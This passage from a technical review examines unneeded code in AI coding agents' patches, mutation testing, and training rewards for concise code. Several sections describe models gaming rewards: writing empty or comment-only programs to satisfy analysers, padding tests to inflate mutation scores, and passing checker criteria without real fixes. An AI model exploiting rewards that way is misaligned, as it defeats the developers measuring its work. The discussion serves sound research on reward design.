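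The main experiment tested TRIM on patches that four agents wrote for Linux kernel crashes. TRIM shortened the patches by 17.9% (SWE-agent), 26.0% (mini-SWE-agent), 26.6% (OpenHands) and 32.9% (CrashFixer). These figures leave out bugs that the agents fixed with a single edit, so the average reduction over all patches would be smaller. Asking an agent to shorten the patches removed at most 13.4%, and in some settings over 40% of its attempts were invalid, for example because the bug came back or the patch got longer. Delta debugging shortened the CrashFixer patches by about as much as TRIM (31.5%) but needed twice as many test runs, each of which took about half an hour.

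TRIM broke only three of 330 patches for SWE-bench Verified, although it too relied on tests from the agent's own work. It left 237 of the patches unchanged, so it broke about 3% of those it shortened, still a far lower rate than for pruning in the Microsoft study. This may be because TRIM checks each removal against all the tests the agent ran, while Goel and colleagues extracted a single test command. If so, their results overstate the risk of pruning.

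### Where the unneeded code comes from

Mathai and colleagues believe the excess is left over from the agent's search and consists of speculative edits and abandoned ideas that it had no reason to remove once the tests passed. If they are right, a clean-up tool could remove most of it, but if models write unneeded code as part of the solution, the models themselves have to change.

Goel and colleagues' results point to the second explanation. They replayed the agents' work, traced each unit to the step that last wrote it, and labelled the purpose of that step, mostly with GPT-6.1 Sol. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units came from debugging steps, such as reproducing the bug or testing a guess. Steps that wrote the fix accounted for 83%, and steps that revised it for another 11%. These results contradicted the hypothesis they had registered before the main study, that much of the unneeded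 code was left over from debugging. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed barely reduced the amount of unneeded code, because most of it had already been written by then.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Suppose an agent first adds a check in the wrong function, sees the tests fail, then fixes the right function and leaves the check behind. Mathai and colleagues would call the check a leftover. Goel and colleagues might well label it as part of the fix, because the agent wrote it as a solution. But this can't explain the whole disagreement, because only about a tenth of the code units came from revisions. Counting every revision as debugging would raise the debugging share from 4% to only 15%.

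TRIM's results also only partly support the leftover theory. If most of the excess came from abandoned attempts, removing whole attempts should eliminate most of it. This accounted for about two thirds of the reduction for mini-SWE-agent, but less than a third for SWE-agent. The rest came from attempts that also contained needed edits. A removable attempt also wasn't necessarily abandoned. An agent might fix the bug and then add an unnecessary safety check, and TRIM would remove the check without showing why the agent wrote it.

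The agents differed too. On SWE-bench Verified, half of the lines that TRIM removed were in scratch scripts, 36% were in build or configuration files, and only 11.5% were in source code. The scripts are clearly leftovers, but they came from SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model than most of those in the Microsoft study, where scratch scripts almost never survived. Results from Luo and colleagues give some idea of how much this depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 136 of SWE-agent's 168 successful patches contained edits to tests or reproduction scripts, compared with 10 of 312 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43 of 333 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

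Luo and colleagues also found that systems which revise their patches repeatedly produce patches that are on average 406% larger than the developer's, compared with 96% larger for other systems. This fits the leftover theory, but the two groups of systems differ in many other ways. A few enormous patches also pull up the averages, and the measured size includes scripts and tests as well as code that the fix needed.

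The kernel tasks probably also make leftovers more common. A kernel crash is hard to trace, so an agent may need several guesses. The only test during TRIM's search was a script that triggers the crash, so TRIM could remove anything that didn't help stop the crash, including sensible error handling. But the kernel tasks can't fully explain the removals, because TRIM also removed about 20% of the changed source lines on SWE-bench Verified.

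Models also write too much code when there is no search. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them in a single answer, so none of the extra code could have been left over from an earlier attempt. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly to validate and clean up the input. Among 530 of the most excessive repairs, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% rewrote how the function worked instead of repairing it.

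This behaviour also depends on how people phrase the request. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the excess fell by about a third and slightly more repairs passed. Training also reduced the excess. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), the precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro's edits dropped by 40 percentage points when the prompt no longer asked for minimal changes. Models seem to treat a request for a repair as a request for a more robust program unless told otherwise.

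The leftover theory probably explains scratch files and some of the excess from older agents on hard tasks, while current models write most of their unneeded source code deliberately, as part of the fix. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because a language model assigned the labels in the Microsoft study and no human checked them. Applying the same labels to TRIM's kernel patches would be a fairly direct test. If most of the removable edits in those patches were also part of the intended fix, the leftover theory would explain little of the unneeded source code.

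## Mutation testing as a check on code and tests

A removal test can only be as good as the tests it reruns, and mutation testing measures how much those tests would catch. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small artificial change, and runs the tests on every copy to see how many changes they detect. The results also give some information about padding, because no test can detect a change to code that does nothing. Mutation testing is a fairly good way to check tests but a poor reward for concise code, because a model can raise the score about as much by testing its padding as by deleting it.

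### The procedure

1. Run the tests on the original program and make sure they pass.
2. Create the changed copies, or mutants, by applying simple rules known as mutation operators. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, use six kinds, which change arithmetic (`+` to `-`), comparisons (`<` to `<=`), logic (`and` to `or`), updates (`+=` to `-=`), constants and signs. Many tools also delete statements.
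3. Run the tests on each mutant. A test kills a mutant by failing on it. A mutant survives if every test passes.
4. Compute the share of mutants that the tests killed:

$$\text{Mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that make at least one test fail}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

Mutation testing is stricter than coverage, which records only whether code ran. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's tests for one Java function that ran every line and took every branch but killed only 4% of the mutants. Another function in the paper checks whether a date is valid, and one mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1`, so it rejects the first of the month. Tests with day 0 or day 15 pass on this mutant, and only a test with day 1 kills it.

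### One mutant per line

Suppose a tool makes one mutant for each of the example module's 40 lines. The model's first tests use only ordinary prices, including one with a space and one that needs rounding. The last column shows the results after the model adds one test, which checks that `"$19.9O"`, `"1.2.3"` and an empty string all give zero.

| Block | Example of a mutant | Mutants | Killed by ordinary prices | Killed with the extra test |
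|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (needed) | `amount * 100` becomes `amount / 100` | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B (unused) | `cents // 100` becomes `cents // 101` | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C (unreachable) | `cents < 0` becomes `cents <= 0` | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D (dead store) | `amount + tax` becomes `amount - tax` | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E (inert) | the loop skips the first character | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| F (unrequested) | `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 10 | 0 | 8 |
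| Total | | 40 | 12 | 20 |

Testing with the ordinary prices detects 12 of the 40 changes, a score of 30%. Two of those 12 are in block E, even though the module would work without it. The price is wrong if the block's loop skips the first character or keeps no characters. The other three changes to E make no difference.

The extra test raises the score to 50%, but the module is no shorter and the test now protects behaviour that nobody asked for. Deleting the 15 dead lines would have raised the score by about as much, to 12 out of 25 (48%). Deleting all the padding would raise it to 100%, so the score does favour shorter code. But a model could get much of that increase just by adding tests. A test of the unused `format_cents` could kill up to eight more mutants and bring the score to 70%.

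The result also depends on the mutation operators. If every mutant deleted its line, the tests with ordinary prices would kill only six of the ten mutants in block A. Block E would make up for any deleted `replace` line, and without `return int(cents)` the program would continue to block C, which returns the same number. Padding can therefore make the tests of needed code look weaker than they are.

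### What a surviving mutant means

With ordinary prices, 28 mutants survive. The ten in block F survive because no test uses a malformed price, and 15 are in dead code. The remaining three change code that runs but don't affect the result. A mutation tool reports all 28 as survivors, and somebody has to work out why each one survived.

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. Judged only by what `to_cents` returns, 18 of the 40 mutants are equivalent (the 15 in dead code and three in E), and no set of tests for that function could score above 55%. If equivalent mutants occurred only in padding, that ceiling would be a good measure of it. But they occur in needed code too. *Lecture 2*, a set of slides on mutation testing, uses a function like this:

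```java
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

Changing `<` to `<=` has no effect here, because when the two numbers are equal it doesn't matter which one the function returns.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that recognising equivalent mutants is undecidable in general. A high mutation score does limit how common equivalent mutants can be. Wang and colleagues' method, which lists surviving mutants in the prompt and asks for tests that kill them, scored 89.5% on one set of short Java functions and 89.1% on another, so at most about 11% of those mutants can have been equivalent. These functions were reference solutions, however, and a padded program like the example could have far more equivalent mutants.

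A practical approximation is to try many inputs. In *GRPO with State Mutations*, Kochar, Pinckney and colleagues (2026) run each mutant of a chip design on a million random tests and set it aside if its output never differs from the original's. This would also work for `to_cents` if enough of the random inputs were malformed prices.

Equivalent mutants do less harm when comparing different tests for the same program. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) leaves them in because they lower the scores of both sets of tests equally. GRPO makes the same kind of comparison when the model writes tests for a fixed program. When the model writes the program, each answer has its own mutants and its own share of equivalent ones, so their effects don't cancel out.

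### Pseudo-tested methods

A coarser kind of mutant removes the whole body of a method. Researchers call a method pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass when its body is removed. Suppose a test calls `format_cents(500)` and doesn't check the result. Every line that the call runs would count as covered, but the test would still pass if the function did nothing.

Emptying a method takes one test run, rather than one for each line or operator, so it is a quick first check. It has the same ambiguity as other mutants. It is very close to a removal test on a whole function. The main difference is that calls to the function still work, which makes it useful for code that other files call, where deleting the function would cause an error whether or not anyone needed its result.

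### Mutants in needed and unneeded code

Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 mutants in code that agents had written for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They then checked how many of the mutants different tests would catch:

| Tests | Mutants in needed code | Mutants in unneeded code | All mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's new or edited tests | 73.2% | 31.2% | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 83.4% | 31.2% | 77.1% |

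Part of the gap in the second row follows from the method, because the benchmark's tests were also used to determine which code counted as needed. The gap in the first row is better evidence, since the agents' tests were not used for that purpose.

Changing one line of a block can make a test fail even when deleting the whole block would not, as with the loop in block E. This is why tests catch 31.2% of the mutants in code they pass without. A line with a killed mutant can therefore still be padding.

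Only 12% of the planted mutants were in unneeded code, but that code contained about 36% of the mutants that survived the benchmark's tests. A survivor is therefore about three times as likely as the average mutant to be in unneeded code, but most survivors are still in code that the task needs. The sample may somewhat understate the share of survivors in unneeded code. Of all the mutants that the tool could have made in the agents' patches, 20% were in unneeded code, and at the same kill rates that code would contain about half of the survivors. Even then, a penalty on surviving mutants would fall on needed code about half the time.

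### Whether mutants resemble real bugs

A mutation score is only useful if tests that kill mutants also catch real bugs. Just and colleagues examined 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they compared sets of tests with and without the one test that exposed it. If mutants are a good substitute for bugs, adding that test should raise the mutation score, and it did for 73% of the bugs.

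Part of that success comes from coverage. In 222 of their 480 comparisons, the added test also ran new lines, and the mutation score rose in 94% of these. In the other 258, where coverage stayed the same, the score rose in only 59%, and the added test killed about two more mutants on average. So a reward based on the score would barely change when a model wrote a test that caught a real bug in code other tests already ran.

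Better operators would help with some of the remaining 95 bugs. Few tools, for instance, swap two arguments of the same type or replace a search for the first match with a search for the last. But the researchers could find no suitable operator for 63 bugs, about 17% of the total.

Papadakis and colleagues raised a more serious objection, that larger test sets tend to kill more mutants and catch more bugs simply because they are larger, so the two abilities would be correlated even if mutants were nothing like bugs. They tested this on 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs in C programs. When the test sets varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and catching the bug were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among test sets of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

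The score still has some value. The researchers also compared the top-scoring 10% of test sets with random sets of the same size. The high-scoring sets were significantly more likely to catch 138 of the Java bugs and 59 of the C bugs, by about 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. So it seems worth aiming for a very high score, while a small difference between two middling scores means little. This is a problem for GRPO, which trains on small differences too. A model can also easily raise its score by writing more tests.

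As with coverage, researchers disagree about how to control for test suite size. Either way, the evidence better supports using mutants to find gaps in tests than treating the mutation score as a precise measurement.

Meta uses mutants to find gaps in its tests. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's system creates mutants with a language model, filters out equivalent ones and writes tests to kill the rest. Engineers accepted over 70% of the tests it proposed across thousands of Android classes, including many that did not increase line coverage. But those engineers could reject a test that protected pointless behaviour, and a training reward involves no such review.

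### Rewarding tests that kill mutants

Most work on mutation rewards trains models to write tests, not programs. The model receives a correct program and must write tests that distinguish that program from its mutants. This work is still relevant to padding because models pad tests too. Zhu, Wang and colleagues asked an existing test-writing model for 20 tests per problem and found that the first five or so accounted for over 85% of the mutation score.

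Their own system, MIST-RL, writes one test at a time. It rewards test number $t$ as follows:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \text{a fixed penalty} & \text{if the test does not run and pass} \\ -\rho_t & \text{if it passes but kills no new mutant} \\ \alpha\, q_t + \beta\, \Delta_t & \text{if it kills at least one new mutant} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta_t$ counts the mutants that this test kills and no earlier test killed, with more weight for those in complex code. The term $q_t$ scores how specific the test's checks are. The penalty for a redundant test, $\rho_t$, grows exponentially with the number of tests, so the model loses more and more reward if it keeps adding tests after it can no longer find useful ones. If the example module were the program under test, another test of an ordinary price would incur a penalty, while the test of malformed prices would earn a reward for killing eight new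 mutants.

On HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, MIST-RL killed 74.0% of mutants with an average of 6.1 tests. The model it started from killed 45.5% with 7.6 tests. Without the redundancy penalty, the kill rate stayed high but the average number of tests rose to 14.2. Counting all kills instead of only new ones lowered the kill rate to 65.1%.

MIST-RL's 28.5-point gain in mutation score did little to help tell right programs from wrong ones, at least on this benchmark of 164 problems. When the researchers used the tests to choose the best of ten candidate programs, MIST-RL's tests led to a correct choice on 48.8% of problems, compared with 45.7% for the original model's tests. That is a difference of five problems, and it shrank to two with 20 candidates.

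### Rewarding short sets of tests

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, train a model to write all its tests in one go. They compared several rewards on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 2,100 Python functions. The plain GRPO reward gave 80% of its weight to the mutation score and 20% to the share of tests that pass on the correct program. The scores count only the first five tests in each answer:

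| Training | Mutation score | Tests counted | Tests that pass on the correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 2.53 | 27.6% |
| Plain GRPO | 18.9% | 3.43 | 42.0% |
| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 4.67 | 72.7% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 2.60 | 68.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude from the second row that a mutation reward alone cannot prevent bloat, which is probably right. It is less clear that the reward made the bloat worse. The untrained model and both of the other trained ones averaged 12 to 16 tests per function, so an average of 2.53 among the first five probably reflects answers that did not run. On two easier benchmarks, where more answers ran, plain GRPO slightly lowered the count. Ockhamareto wrote only about three tests in total.

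It achieves this with two additions to the plain reward. One is a bonus for answers that no other answer in the group beats. One answer beats another if it scores at least as high with no more tests, and either scores higher or uses fewer tests. With this rule, nobody has to decide in advance how many mutants an extra test should be worth. The same rule could apply to programs, so that if two versions of `to_cents` passed the same tests, the longer one would lose the bonus.

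The other addition gives separate credit to each test within an answer. Suppose an answer has three tests, which are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. Their average contribution is 0.14, so they differ from it by +0.26, −0.12 and −0.14. Half of each difference is added to the training signal for that test's text. The model then learns to write more tests like the first, whereas plain GRPO would have reinforced all three equally. Without this credit the mutation score was 41.2%, and without the bonus for short answers it was 40.0%. In both cases the answers also had more tests.

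Under the paper's definition of the bonus, a longer answer can never disqualify a shorter one, so an answer that gives up quality for brevity can beat a longer and better one, contrary to what the paper states. Suppose one answer has a single test that kills a third of the mutants, and another has three tests that kill half. Both keep the basic bonus of 0.15, but the shorter one can earn up to an extra 0.15 for its length, slightly more than the 0.13 it loses on mutation score. Doubling the bonus lowered the mutation score from 49.9% to 47.2%.

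The gains also extend to bugs in code written by people. The researchers replaced the mutants with people's wrong submissions to programming contest problems. Ockhamareto's tests caught 44.6% of these, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL and 11.6% for the untrained model. But almost a third of its tests in the table were wrong or did not run. That may be acceptable for a developer who can discard them, but such tests would be harmful if used to compute another model's reward.

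### Why correctness has to come first

Suppose a model writes a test that expects `to_cents("$5.00")` to return 7. The test fails on the original program and on all 40 mutants. If the harness counted every failure as a kill, this wrong test would score 100%.

Kochar and colleagues, from MIT and NVIDIA, guard against this when they train a small model to plan tests for chip designs. Their reward has four parts:

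$$R = r_o + w\, r_m + r_j + r_c$$

The first part, $r_o$, is 1 if the correct design passes the test and 0 otherwise. The second, $r_m$, is the share of faulty designs that fail the test, and its weight $w$ is 1 only if the correct design passes. The other two parts add up to 0.8 for another language model's assessment of the plan and 0.2 for avoiding stray non-English characters.

The rule matters here because most of the plans are wrong. Before training, only 15.7% of plans led to tests that the correct design passed, so without the rule much of the mutation reward would have gone to tests that reject everything. After training, that share rose to 33.3%, and the share of plans that also caught a faulty design rose from 6.7% to 13.9%.

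However, the rule covers only the mutation part of the reward. A plan that the correct design fails can still receive the full 1.0 from the last two parts, the same reward as a plan that only gets the correct design to pass. It would be safer to make the score from the other model's opinion depend on correctness as well.

### Who should write the tests

All of these systems check the tests against a correct program, which a coding agent doesn't have when it writes both the program and its tests. If it checks the tests on its own program, any mistake or unrequested behaviour there will look correct. For example, the test that expects zero for `"$19.9O"` passes on the example module and kills eight mutants, so it counts as a good test by every measure in this section.

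Agents do write tests like this. Goel and colleagues looked at patches that contained both unneeded code and changes to tests, and found that 37.8% of the test changes referred to names that existed only in the unneeded code. In about half of the patches with tests, the agent wrote all the tests after the last needed change to the code. In only 8.7% did the record include a test failing before the fix and passing after it.

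The tests behind a padding reward should therefore come from whoever set the task, and the model shouldn't be able to add to them. This has a drawback, because the benchmark's tests miss many mutants, and the agents' tests caught 22.7% of those. But these extra catches were about twice as common in unneeded code (9.3% of mutants) as in needed code (4.6%), so some of the apparent improvement comes from testing padding.

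When a task has a reference solution, a reasonable compromise is for the harness to run the model's tests on it and keep only those that pass. Block A alone stops with an error on `"$19.9O"`, so the test that expects zero would fail there and the harness would discard it. The harness would sometimes discard a sensible test too, when the task left a choice open and the model chose differently from the reference. That seems a smaller problem than letting a model's unfiltered tests be used to judge whether its own code was necessary.

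### What it costs

Mutation testing takes a lot of computation because the tests have to run once for every mutant. The agents' patches in the Microsoft study could have produced 96,790 mutants, or about 14 per patch, and the researchers ran only a small sample. Huang and colleagues excluded functions with more than 500 mutants from their main evaluation. Running tests and scoring mutants took about 60% of their training time.

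They kept it that low by creating the mutants for each function once and reusing them for every answer, which cut the time to score an answer from about 110 seconds to about one. Reuse works only because the program stays the same while the tests vary, so if the model writes the program, every answer needs new mutants. Their training used 256 answers per step, so at 110 seconds each, scoring one step would take nearly eight hours of machine time instead of about four minutes.

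Bruches and colleagues trained a model to predict from the text alone, without running anything, whether a new test will pass, increase coverage and kill more mutants. It processed their samples in under three hours, while running them took several days. But its predictions about mutants were only moderately accurate, with an F1 score of 0.63, and it rated 27% of one model's tests as useful when the true figure was 8%. Nobody has yet used the predictor as a training reward, and a code model trained that way could easily learn to write tests that the predictor overrates.

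It takes less compute to run mutation testing once per task, on the reference solution, before training starts. Tasks whose tests kill few mutants need better tests, or should at least not carry a penalty based on removal tests. Each answer then needs only the ordinary tests and a static check for dead code.

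## Putting the measure into a training reward

A reward has to be a single number, so training against dead code requires a formula that combines the amount of dead code with the test results. Some obvious formulas reward a model for writing nothing. Others work reasonably well, and several teams have trained models to write cleaner code or make smaller edits, usually without reducing the number of tasks they solve. But none of these experiments tested a dead-code penalty by itself, and one large comparison suggests that sampling a few programs and keeping the cleanest works about as well as training.

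### Combining quality with correctness

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, use one in REAL, a system that trains models on both test results and the findings of a code analyser:

$$R = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha) c$$

Here $c$ is the share of tests that the program passes, and $q$ is 1 if the analyser finds nothing wrong and 0 if it finds anything at all. REAL averages the two, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. (Code that crashes gets −1, but an empty program runs without an error and simply produces no output.)

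The table applies this sum and two other formulas to four versions of `to_cents`. It assumes an analyser that finds the 11 unreachable lines in the example module.

| Version | $q$ | $c$ | Equal-weight sum | Product, $q \times c$ | Gated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The full 40-line module | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.945 |
| A clean version that fails half the tests | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
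| An empty program | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two scores gives the empty program the same reward as the full, working module, and gives the half-broken version more than either. Multiplying them gives the empty program zero, but it also gives the full module zero, so multiplying only makes sense if the quality score has more than two values.

The last column uses a correctness gate, which looks at quality only after the program has passed its tests:

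$$R = P \times (1 - \lambda d)$$

$P$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the number of dead lines, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per line, here 0.005. Every correct program now earns more than every incorrect one, as long as the total penalty stays below 1. The penalty would reach 1 at 200 dead lines, so it needs a cap.

The gate needs more care if the reward also gives partial credit for passing some of the tests. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests would earn 0.95, slightly more than the full module. In that case, adding a bonus for clean code that passes every test is safer than subtracting a penalty for dead code from programs that pass.

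Masud and colleagues recommend some form of correctness filter for most tasks where tests take few resources to run. One of their examples is Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes its tests.

Robeyns and Aitchison use a graded quality score without a gate. Their analysers assign each finding a severity, with weights from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault, and the score depends on the total weight $W$:

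$$R = 0.2 \times \text{format} + 0.3 \times c + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

Suppose the analysers report only three unused names in the example module, each with a weight of 1: `format_cents`, `label` and, wrongly, `to_cents`. The module then gets a reward of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.625. An empty but correctly formatted answer has no findings and gets 0.7. Block A alone gets 0.75, because the false report about `to_cents` halves its quality score.

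This formula also rewards removing the last finding much more than removing earlier ones. Going from one finding of weight 1 to none adds 0.25 to the reward, while going from four to three adds only 0.025. The model therefore has a much stronger incentive to finish cleaning an almost clean program than to tidy a messy one.

### What GRPO does with a small penalty

In both of these formulas the weights look like a way to control how much quality matters. In GRPO they control it less than one would expect. GRPO converts the reward $r_i$ of each answer into an advantage, which says how strongly to encourage or discourage that answer:

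$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers to the same prompt, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards for those answers are.

Suppose the model writes block A twice and the full module twice. All four versions pass, so the gated rewards are 1, 1, 0.945 and 0.945. The mean is 0.9725 and the standard deviation is 0.0275, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two correct and two wrong programs would get the same advantages. A penalty ten times smaller would also produce them.

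Now suppose only one short and one long program pass, and the other two fail. The rewards are 1, 0.945, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.06, 0.94, −1.00 and −1.00. The gap in advantage between the short and long programs that pass has shrunk from 2 to 0.11.

This is partly useful, because the penalty gives GRPO a training signal when every sample passes. But it also means that a low $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee a mild penalty. As a model improves, all of its samples pass on more tasks, and on those tasks the penalty is the only training signal.

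GRPO also magnifies the analyser's mistakes. If two of four correct programs use a plug-in loader that the analyser can't follow, GRPO discourages those two as strongly as if they had failed their tests. A developer can avoid this by leaving out the division, which would reduce the advantages in the first example to ±0.0275.

The division also makes a gate more important. Suppose all four programs are wrong and the analyser flags two of them. An equal-weight sum gives rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which again become +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the model learns to write clean programs that don't work. With a gate, all four rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the task, which is better.

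Another part of GRPO works against the penalty. The version that Robeyns and Aitchison use averages the training objective over the tokens of each answer, so an advantage of −1 is spread more thinly over a long program than over a short one. If the full module has four times as many tokens as block A, each of its tokens is discouraged only a quarter as strongly as it would be in a program of block A's length. This is also why GRPO tends to favour long wrong answers.

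### Rewards built on code analysers

Yao and colleagues tested REAL on programming problems and on database and security tasks. For the programming problems, which they call APPS+, the quality signal came from MyPy, a tool that checks the types of values in Python programs. They trained models with each half of the reward alone and with both:

| Reward | 0.5B model: solved | 0.5B model: no MyPy findings | 7B model: solved | 7B model: no MyPy findings |
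|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

The small model shows why quality can't be the only reward. It learned to produce code that MyPy almost never flagged but that almost never worked. In earlier experiments on another dataset, a model learned to write empty programs or programs containing only comments.

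The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2.5 points of correctness when trained on quality alone. Perhaps it could already solve many of the problems and could satisfy MyPy without losing that ability. Relying on this would be risky, because an empty program still earns the full quality reward and the model might learn to write one with longer training.

The combined reward worked at both model sizes, even though it is an ungated sum, which rewards clean code whether or not the code is correct. But about two thirds of the small model's answers were clean and wrong, and each of those that ran without crashing received at least 0.5. A gate would have given them no reward for being clean.

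Probably little of this improvement concerns dead code. The paper lists unreachable code among the things its checks cover, but MyPy reports it only if the user turns on an option, and the paper's example of MyPy's findings shows a missing type annotation and arithmetic on text. The published score is a single pass rate for all findings. Before training, MyPy flagged 84% of the 7B model's programs, and the reference solutions average only about 150 tokens. Most programs this short are unlikely to have contained unreachable code but could easily have lacked type annotations, so REAL probably taught its models to annotate types.

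Leaving quality out of the reward can also do harm. On the database tasks, a 7B model wrote queries that were safe from SQL injection, a common attack, 88% of the time before training and 6% of the time after training on tests alone. On APPS+, however, training on tests barely changed the MyPy pass rate. So test rewards sometimes have little effect on a quality the tests don't measure and sometimes sharply reduce it, and nobody has checked which happens with dead code.

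Robeyns and Aitchison's reward is closer to the subject, because it includes findings from Vulture. They trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without the quality part:

| Model | Quality score without it | With it | Tests passed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

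The smallest model's correctness fell by more than a quarter. Quality made up 0.5 of the reward and correctness 0.3, so a weak model can earn more reward by tidying its code than by trying to make it work.

To check that the higher scores meant better code, the researchers showed reviewers pairs of programs from the two versions of the Qwen model, without saying which version wrote which. The reviewers preferred the program from the model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs. This is the best evidence that an analyser-based reward can produce code that people like better, but it doesn't show what they liked about it. Besides leaving out the unused `import math`, the better program in the published example adds type hints and handles empty input early, and Vulture is only one of several analysers in the reward. The analysers do at least run in well under a second per program.

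*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One reward was the score from Pylint, a Python checker that flags problems including unreachable code and unused variables and imports. The study measured only whether the trained models solved problems, so the results don't show whether dead code became rarer.

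These models could still solve problems after training on the Pylint score alone. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of problems solved rose from 82.5% to 86.2% on one benchmark and fell from 88.4% to 85.4% on another. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to running tests. That conclusion seems too strong, because they ran each setting only once and the differences often amount to a few problems. They also found that replacing tests with static checks halved the training time for some models, but a gated reward still has to run the tests.

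A model could raise its Pylint score by adding padding that Pylint doesn't flag, and the reachable-code ratio is also open to padding. By default, Pylint bases the score on the weighted number of findings divided by the number of statements. A 10-statement program with one warning scores 9 out of 10, and adding 30 statements with no findings raises the score to 9.75.

The study also compared adding rewards together with introducing them in stages. Two of the models were diffusion models, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. One of these, DiffuCoder, solved 65.2% of problems in the HumanEval benchmark before training. It solved 57.3% after training on the sum of four rewards (format, syntax, Pylint and tests), and 64.6% when the researchers introduced the same rewards one at a time, moving on once the model did well enough.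 Qwen2.5-Coder also did better with stages, solving 90.2% compared with 87.2%.

These stages put tests last to give the model something easy to learn first. For a dead-code penalty, it seems more sensible to start with tests and add the penalty only once the model solves a fair share of its tasks. The researchers did not try that. They also trained the diffusion models without scaling the rewards and the other two models with scaling, so this setting may explain some of the apparent difference between the two kinds of model.

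### Rewards for smaller edits

Another approach is to penalise the size of a change, regardless of what kind of code it contains. This would penalise inert code and unrequested behaviour as well as dead code, whenever they made the edit larger.

The clearest result comes from Li, Long and colleagues (2025), in *BitsAI-Fix*, which describes a system at ByteDance that repairs the problems reported by code checkers. The model writes its repair as blocks, each of which replaces one piece of text with another. A repair earns 0.3 if the code compiles and another 0.7 if it fixes the problem, and loses 0.1 for each block beyond the one it should need. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with three versions of the reward and tested it on 2,271 problems in the Go language:

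| Reward | Problems fixed | Repairs with surplus blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if fixed, otherwise 0 | 82.78% | 6.21% |
| Partial credit for compiling | 84.02% | 7.62% |
| The same, with the penalty | 84.68% | 1.72% |

The penalty removed more than three quarters of the redundant repairs with no visible downside. At 0.1, it is small compared with the reward for a fix. But the researchers trained with GRPO and eight samples per problem, so on problems where most samples succeeded, the penalty may have had much more influence than you would expect from its size.

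There are two reasons to be cautious. First, "fixed" means only that the code compiled and the checker no longer reported the problem, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn to satisfy those checks without repairing the code properly. Second, the penalty counts blocks, not lines, so a model can put any amount of unnecessary code into one block. In one case from the deployed system, a developer rejected a repair for a possible number overflow that also reworded an error message and added a return statement.

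Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, measure the edit itself. They noticed that models often rewrite more than they need to when they edit code by another model, for example by renaming a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td`. Their reward is a product:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33 \, D_m / D_h} \times (0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}})$$

In the first factor, $D_m$ is the size of the model's edit and $D_h$ is the size of the human developer's edit. An edit's size is $(\text{characters changed} + 1) \times (\text{lines changed} + 1)$. In the second factor, $b$ is 1 if the program builds, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

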